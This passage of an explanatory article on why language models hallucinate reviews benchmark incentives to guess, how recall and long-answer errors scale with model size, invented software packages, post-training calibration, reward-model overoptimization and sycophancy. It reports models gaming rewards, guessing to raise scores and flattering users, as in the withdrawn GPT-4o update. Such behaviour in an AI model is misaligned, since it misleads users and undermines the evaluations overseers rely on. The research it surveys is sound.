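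The theorems therefore apply to base models. Post-training can make a model more truthful by making it less calibrated as a predictor of text, and developers have greatly reduced hallucinations this way. Some hallucinations remain, and the theorems alone can't explain why.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays at random will get about three right and make about 997 false statements. It will still score about three points more than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

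A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a model has a probability p of being right and loses L points for being wrong, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

"I don't know" still scores zero, so answering has a better expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
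|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its scoring guide could still rank that answer below a passable one containing made-up information. The paper argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would therefore do little as long as the tests that decide a model's reputation reward guessing. It recommends that the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in each question, as some school exams do.

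Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026, *Nature* version). They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, then repeated the test with a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. Each cell of the table shows the figure without the safeguard, then the figure with it. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two scores.

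| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard removed about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers and about two thirds of those from each of the other models. It also lowered every model's share of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring included a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

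When the researchers stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models estimate accurately whether their answers were correct.

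The experiment shows that accuracy scores can count against a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected one for that reason, or how much less a model would invent if they trained it with penalties for wrong answers. Developers choose their own training rewards, so they could penalize wrong answers without waiting for public benchmarks to change. The right penalty depends on the use, because a wrong weight limit for a lift could injure someone, while a wrong guess at an acronym is only a nuisance. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, which makes ordinary questions without a stated penalty more realistic in that respect.

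### What a model may know without stating it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a good argument that better prediction should bring a model closer to the truth. In his example, a detective announces the murderer's name on the last page of a novel. A model that reliably predicts the name in novels it has never seen must, in some sense, have used the clues. More generally, events in the world shape much of what people write, so an accurate internal model of the world helps predict text.

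Accurate knowledge can help a model predict false statements. A model trained on both medical journals and conspiracy forums will predict each better if it represents what the evidence supports and, separately, what each group believes. Its output then depends on which kind of text it is continuing. On this view, a model can give a false answer even if it represents the correct one.

Several experiments suggest that models have some information about which statements are true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the numbers a model computes internally while processing a sentence. When half the sentences were true and half were false, it classified 71% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the model. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment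 also relied on information the models already had, since nobody told them which of their answers were wrong.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text, because a good predictor's output includes invented details. Such a model could still represent that a statement was a guess.

But prompting can only draw out what a model has learned. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts that encouraged or discouraged truthfulness, the share of truthful answers changed considerably, but the share that were both truthful and informative did not. The prompts that encouraged truthfulness seem to have made GPT-3's answers more cautious without drawing out much more of what it had learned. Another reason for doubt is that the base models Wen and colleagues tested switched back and forth between judging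 claims by their truth and by how plausible they sounded.

The argument from world knowledge is most convincing for facts that can be derived from others, such as arithmetic products, proofs and perhaps the identity of a fictional murderer. For these facts, a lower loss can reflect better reasoning, and the theorems give no reason to expect errors. The argument is weakest for isolated details that appear once or never in the training text. A model can at best express uncertainty about these, and pretraining does little to encourage that unless the people who wrote the text also expressed uncertainty. Post-training can teach a model to do so, although human ratings can also teach it to flatter its users.

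## What larger models know and how often they invent facts

How often a model states falsehoods depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it doesn't know. Larger models usually know more, especially about uncommon subjects. How readily a model says "I don't know" depends heavily on post-training and varies greatly among leading models. Studies that combine knowledge and willingness to admit ignorance into one measure can make the same trend look like progress or decline.

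### Recall of common and rare topics

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested what models know by asking 38 of them for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. References are easy to check because a real paper has a fixed title, authors, year and journal. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue of research, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The researchers told the models to return only the list, and the models refused just one of the 912 requests, so the scores mostly reflect knowledge rather than caution.

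An automated service called SourceVerify looked up the roughly 8,900 references that the models produced. A reference gained points for details that matched a real work and lost points for details that contradicted it. Another language model judged whether it was relevant to the topic, and the combined quality score ran from 0 to 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on 94% of ratings in a sample, and it never accepted an invented reference. (Smith co-founded the service, so the other authors ran that check.)

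The group fitted a formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The table gives the formula's predictions for a common topic and a rare one.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
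|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

On climate change, most of the improvement comes by the time a model reaches 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, a rare topic. The published coefficients imply that a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 there, though Smith and colleagues put the figure at about 50 trillion.

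Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models hardly recalled anything and filled in a template instead. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B produced a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

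Size alone explains 42% of the variance in the scores, and size and topic together explain 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. Fine-tuning can also affect how much a model recalls. Hermes, a fine-tuned version of the largest Llama model, scored 0.70, while the original scored 0.64. Letting a model reason before answering did not make up for missing knowledge. It lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, though it raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter one.

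For mixtures of experts, total size seems to matter more than the number of parameters active at once. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it scored 0.75. Ordinary models with 24 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.22 and 0.33. A developer can therefore store many facts in a model that takes fairly little compute to run, if there is enough memory to hold it.

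Smith and colleagues propose that facts interfere with one another inside a model. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, so looking up one fact also picks up faint traces of others. Random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the interference from any one other concept. The more often the training text mentions a fact, the stronger that fact's signal. The model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than the interference, so a larger model, which has less interference, can recall facts that its training text mentions less often.

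The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. No one outside the companies knows how often each topic appears in their training data, so the group used the number of scholarly works instead. A topic with millions of works also has many more correct answers, which could make ten correct references easier to produce even if the model remembered no single paper better. The formula also leaves out loss and the number of training tokens. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on TriviaQA, so training a small model for longer might improve its recall more than a formula based on size predicts.

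### Errors that build up in long answers

A model's output becomes part of the text it continues, so if it invents a university for a scientist, it may go on to invent a supervisor there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this problem grows with model size and that larger models are therefore less reliable, but the paper's measurements support a narrower conclusion.

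In the main experiment, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters wrote long answers to questions from a set called LongFact++, with their reasoning mode switched off. A Claude model then split each answer into claims and searched the web to judge whether each one was supported. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to these judgements to estimate the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise by the end. Multiplying the two gives the rise in percentage points, and adding this to the starting share gives the share at the end.

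| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Implied error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The end of an answer becomes more accurate with every increase in model size. The largest model makes fewer errors at the end of its answers than the 1.7-billion-parameter model makes at the start. The relative rise in errors from start to end looks alarming in larger models partly because their starting error rate is lower. An error rate of 63% can rise by at most 59% before it reaches 100%, whereas one of 11% could rise by about 800%.

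Accuracy does decline over the course of an answer, though, and on most measures it declines more in the larger models. The odds of an error grow by a factor of 1.5 over the smallest model's answers and 3.1 over the largest's. Comparing odds avoids distortion from the 100% ceiling. The factor doesn't rise steadily with model size, since it is 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the 14-billion one. A reader who checks only the opening of a long answer will overestimate the accuracy of the rest, especially if a large model wrote it.

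Results on two other sets of questions are less encouraging. On biographies, the implied error rate at the end of an answer fell from about 99% for the smallest model to 36% for the 14-billion-parameter one, but was 45% for the largest. That reversal could be noise, because there were only 64 biographies and the estimates have wide margins of error. On WildHallucinations, which covers people and things that real users asked chatbots about, the rate fell only from about 92% to 85%. The checker counted a claim as an error if it wasn't in the web pages consulted, at most ten per subject, so some true claims were probably marked as errors. Even so, this is the paper's best evidence that larger models can be almost as unreliable as smaller ones in the later parts of an answer.

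Chakrabarti also measured how often one error follows another. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model made an error after 74% of its supported claims and 80% of its unsupported ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The larger model made errors less often in both cases, but its risk of an error was 1.71 times as high after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.08 times for the smallest model.

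One error may cause the next, or difficult claims may occur together. An answer about an obscure chemist may get the nationality right and then get a whole paragraph about early publications wrong. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti had a larger model from the same family assign its own token probabilities as the smaller model wrote. Where the two models diverged strongly, the method made tokens with an unusual level of disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The reduction shows that the choice of tokens matters, but some of it may come from the better knowledge reflected in the larger model's probabilities. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what a method without a larger model could achieve.

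Errors that follow other errors are also harder to detect. One common check, similar to the safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment, generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. This measure was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a run. Once a model has named an invented university, for example, it may consistently name the same invented supervisor.

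### Impossible requests and invented names

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on 270 programming requests that had no correct answer. Some asked for something a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible software that nobody had published. The right response was usually to point out the problem. Across all the models, 54% of the responses contained made-up content and 31% were refusals.

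The table gives the share of responses with made-up content. The last column covers only made-up packages (ready-made pieces of code) for JavaScript and Rust.

| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

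Size helped much more with theoretical impossibilities than with invented names. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented packages in the last column. For one, it gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

These groups differ in more than size, because Dasu and colleagues stored the parameters of the 12 smaller models less precisely to save memory, which may have made those models worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters share a training recipe, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Both made up content for 46% of the requests. The larger model did so slightly less often for theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often for plausible names (80% against 79%).

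This difference makes sense because textbooks discuss famous impossibility results many times, and a model can infer that a request conflicts with them. Hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. To reject an invented name, the model has to detect that it has learned nothing about the package, even though the name looks just like those of many real packages. A visible flaw makes rejection much more likely, as models accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages but 94% of correctly spelled names of invented JavaScript packages.

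How often models made things up also varied with the wording of the request. They did so in 64% of responses to requests for internal documentation, but in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this gap may come from the tasks themselves. The opposite error was rare, as the models wrongly refused just one of 1,547 solvable requests.

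Longer reasoning may help models avoid making things up in response to invented names. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, made things up for 31% of the plausible names, the lowest rate in the study. But on 28 of 361 requests, including eight solvable ones, it reached its 16,384-token limit without giving an answer.

Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to suggest. A programming tool can prevent much of this, whatever the model's size, by looking up each name in the official list of packages. The lookup would miss some cases, such as the 18% of made-up responses about plausible names in which the code was real and only the comments or explanation were false.

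### How often leading models guess

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several generations of models, up to GPT-4, on questions of varying difficulty. The newer models gave more right answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models would have avoided. The models differed in both size and how much they were trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. It also does not show whether developers could train later models to decline more often.

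*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores knowledge and guessing separately. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions in 42 subjects, including one on the heating value of coal coke. Models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

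The test's main measures are

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

and

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are false.

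In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Haiku therefore had the better net score, about −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models.

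By autumn 2026, leading models knew far more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses a revised question set that leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table shows its three highest net scores. Artificial Analysis published at least two figures in each row, and the rest are approximate because they are calculated from those figures using the definitions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
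|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score was not among the top three, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

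Models can also change how much they guess without knowing much more. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to the same site's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both models, 56% and 55%, so wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 22%.

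The drop was even larger between two OpenAI models, from a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Accuracy rose by only four points. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall steeply, so lower loss had not stopped it from guessing at nearly every question it couldn't answer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but it was tested on the revised questions, so the higher rate doesn't show that guessing had increased again.

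General ability is also a poor guide to how often a model guesses. In spring 2026, Grok 4.20 scored nine points below the leading models on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, but its hallucination rate of about 22% was a record low at the time, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

All these rates come from questions that Artificial Analysis chose because they are difficult for models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. Models that can search the web may also avoid many of these errors. The figures are more useful for comparing how models respond when they lack the answer.

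### How post-training changes confidence and caution

Post-training can make a model's answers more accurate but its probabilities less informative. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible years for a treaty. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it will be right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), compared with 40% if it always chooses the most likely year.

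Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers pushes the model towards giving the likeliest year every time. Accuracy improves by six percentage points, but the model's probability for that year rises towards 100% while its chance of being right is still only 40%. This mismatch may be one reason why GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning.

Developers can also separately train whether a model answers at all. Suppose a hypothetical model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 20 and 10% on the other 40. The table shows what happens if training leads it to answer only above a certain level of confidence.

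| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Above 50% confidence | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Above 90% confidence | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% | 36 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Declining the 40 hardest questions prevents 36 wrong answers and loses only four right ones. Declining the next 20 prevents eight more wrong answers but loses 12 right ones. The changes between versions of Gemini and GPT could have come about in a similar way, although the published results don't show what Google and OpenAI changed. Better base models may also have contributed, particularly for GPT-6 Astra.

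To decline the right questions, a model must be able to tell which ones it is likely to get wrong. A developer can teach it this by asking each question several times, then training it to answer the questions it usually gets right and decline those it usually gets wrong. The examples have to match what the particular model knows. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't already know made it hallucinate more. Such examples train the model to state things it has no basis for, even though each statement is true.

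Base models already have some of the information they need to decline questions they can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found in 2025 that models contain internal features that indicate whether they recognise a name. Altering these features made a chat model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't. The researchers had identified the features in the base model, so post-training had probably linked an existing recognition signal to refusal. This would also explain why plausible package names mislead models so easily, since they resemble names the models have seen many times.

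A model that learns caution on short questions may not apply it elsewhere. In The Decoder's initial tests on a fact-checking task, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, even though the newer model guessed far less on AA-Omniscience. The trial was small and informal, but fact-checking also requires a model to search for evidence and judge it, which it doesn't learn by declining hard questions.

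## Whether lower loss makes models more useful

A true answer isn't useful if it doesn't address the user's request or takes longer to check than to work out from scratch. Researchers measure usefulness by which answers people prefer, how much time a model saves them, how good the finished work is, and whether the model did the task as asked. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

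### Training for approval

OpenAI showed that people can prefer a model with higher pretraining loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further on human ratings. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The power law for model size that Kaplan's group fitted gives pretraining losses of about 2.33 and 1.60 for models of those sizes.

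Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 could evidently already do many of these tasks but often did not respond to the prompt as a request.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then had raters compare several answers to the same prompt. It used the comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), with σ again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise

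average reward − c × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and c sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/c) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.3. If the model initially gives the two answers equally often and c is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e³, or about 20. The model then gives that answer about 95% of the time.

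### Optimising an imperfect reward

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgement, and a language model that optimises it hard enough will exploit its mistakes. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As training went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed

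R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d),

where d is the square root of KL, and a and b are fitted constants. The slope is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the entire gain has disappeared by d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far from the start. In terms of KL, that is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| KL from the starting model | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
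| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | about 0 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

A better base model gave little protection against overoptimization. The larger language models started with better answers and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as the smaller models' did, with a similar gap between the two reward models' scores. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence either.

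Developers would like to know how many human comparisons to buy to move the peak further out, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's group varied the amount of preference data and found no explicit law for its effect.

Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Discouraging long answers did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so larger models may do a little better.

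A flawed reward can also affect several generations of models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI models learned in training to mention creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which developed the same fixation.

### Flattery

A reward model that reproduces human ratings perfectly can still reward the wrong qualities, because the ratings themselves can. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

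The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models a short biography that revealed the user's opinions, then asked the models for their own. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, more often gave answers that matched the user's views, even before any training on human feedback. This could be a by-product of better prediction, since a biography contains clues about which answer is likely to follow. But nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found no such tendency at any size. Lower loss may make a model better at tailoring its answers to the user, but it doesn't seem to always lead the model to do so.

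OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because the model praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which had weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The problem arose in post-training, so measuring pretraining loss would not have revealed it.

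Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its models by ratings or return visits would count the flattery as an improvement.

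Preference still has some value as a measure, because capable models often please people. On 7 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the main rankings on Arena, a site where users compare unlabelled answers, and all eight of Artificial Analysis's capability indices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. By contrast, GPT-5.5 topped several rankings of ability in April but came only seventh for text on Arena, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*.

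### Time saved and quality of work

Trials that time people at work rely less on opinion. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator was randomly given one of 13 language models or none. They completed 1,800 short tasks and earned a bonus for high grades. A text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it.

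With each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, received grades 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, and earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses. Most of the gain in speed went to translators who had been slow on an unaided first task, who took 21.1% less time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% less for the faster translators.

Merali found that translators took an eighth less time with a model trained on ten times the compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that much extra compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The study can't show how much of the time saved came from lower loss, because Merali recorded compute rather than loss, and the models also differed in age, training text and post-training. Translation is probably a favourable case too, because the web contains a lot of translated text and the task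 is close to what models are trained to do in pretraining.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants revised reports, analysed experiments and made slides, again using one of 13 models or no model.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
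|---|---|---|
| Average task | 10 minutes without AI | 26 minutes |
| Less time per tenfold compute | 12.3% | about 6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Higher grade per tenfold compute | 0.25 points | no clear change (analytical tasks) |

Access to a model raised base pay per minute by 81% and average grades from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8%.

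Merali estimated how much of that 8% came from compute by multiplying the effect of a tenfold increase by the actual growth in compute, about sixfold a year. This gave 4.8% a year. Merali calls the remaining 3.5% of the unrounded 8.3% total algorithmic progress, though it also includes better post-training and users' growing experience. Compute's share is therefore 58%, although the paper's summary gives 56%.

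The exact split is unreliable because the effect of compute is so uncertain. The estimate (p = 0.31) is compatible with anything from 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute, so compute could account for all of the annual gain or none of it. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so the compute figure may include some of the algorithmic progress. Merali assigned workers without AI to month zero, the launch of ChatGPT. If the trend line includes them, part of the 8% comes from having a model at all rather than a newer one.

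On analytical tasks, experts rated the quality of the models' unedited answers 0.51 points higher for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People working with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. They improved weak models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

Merali concludes that people limit what they get from a strong model. Laziness alone doesn't explain this well, because submitting the best models' answers unedited would usually have earned a grade of 5, which doubled a worker's pay. Workers may instead have asked for help with parts of a task, whereas the models working alone were given the whole assignment. If so, training people to use the models could improve their work without any change in loss.

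Tasks that required several steps with outside software benefited much less. Earnings, including bonuses, rose by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analytical work. But the participants had only a basic chat window, so the trial probably understates what later models can do with their own tools.

### Professional work done by the model alone

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models without a human partner. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and might involve a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work from a model and from a professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rated its work at least as good as the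 professional's.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, at 47.6%. The table shows OpenAI's models, with figures from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | At least as good as the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The score rose by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved, which shows that post-training and better tools can make a model far more useful at nearly constant loss. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* draws the same lesson from OpenAI's ability to keep up with its rivals on an older base model, but it also credits Google, Anthropic and xAI with large gains from pretraining. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained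 base model since GPT-4.5*, GPT-5.5 had the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. It gained only two points over GPT-5.4, but scores may be harder to raise near the top, so the small gain doesn't show that the new base model was of little use.

Some improvements needed no training. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost comparisons mostly because they hadn't followed the instructions, but GPT-5 lost many because of bad formatting, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts by viewing them as images, the squares disappeared and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

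A model can save time even if it often fails. Suppose an expert needs H hours for a task and R hours to check the model's attempt, and redoes the work when the attempt isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

R + (1 − p) × H.

If a task takes an expert seven hours (H) and checking the model's attempt takes one hour (R), the model saves 1.7 hours per task at a success rate of 39% and 4.9 hours at 85%. The model is worth trying whenever its success rate, p, exceeds R/H, which is 14% here. On a ten-minute task that takes five minutes to check, it would have to succeed more than half the time. These calculations assume that the expert notices every bad attempt.

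GDPval gives the model all the information a task needs, but much of real work consists of finding that information. Models score much lower on tests that require them to find it themselves. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, the facts are spread across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. SemiAnalysis's GDPx, published in November, gives models up to eight hours per task in a simulated workplace. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reported that the top score was 12% and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

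Strict marking also keeps these scores low, as it does on tests that require every token of a long answer to be right. A model can therefore do a lot of useful work and still score low, though a client who has to find the missing details may not consider the work useful. On AA-Briefcase, stronger models tended to satisfy the obvious requirements but miss details that depended on combining several sources, which makes their failures harder to notice.

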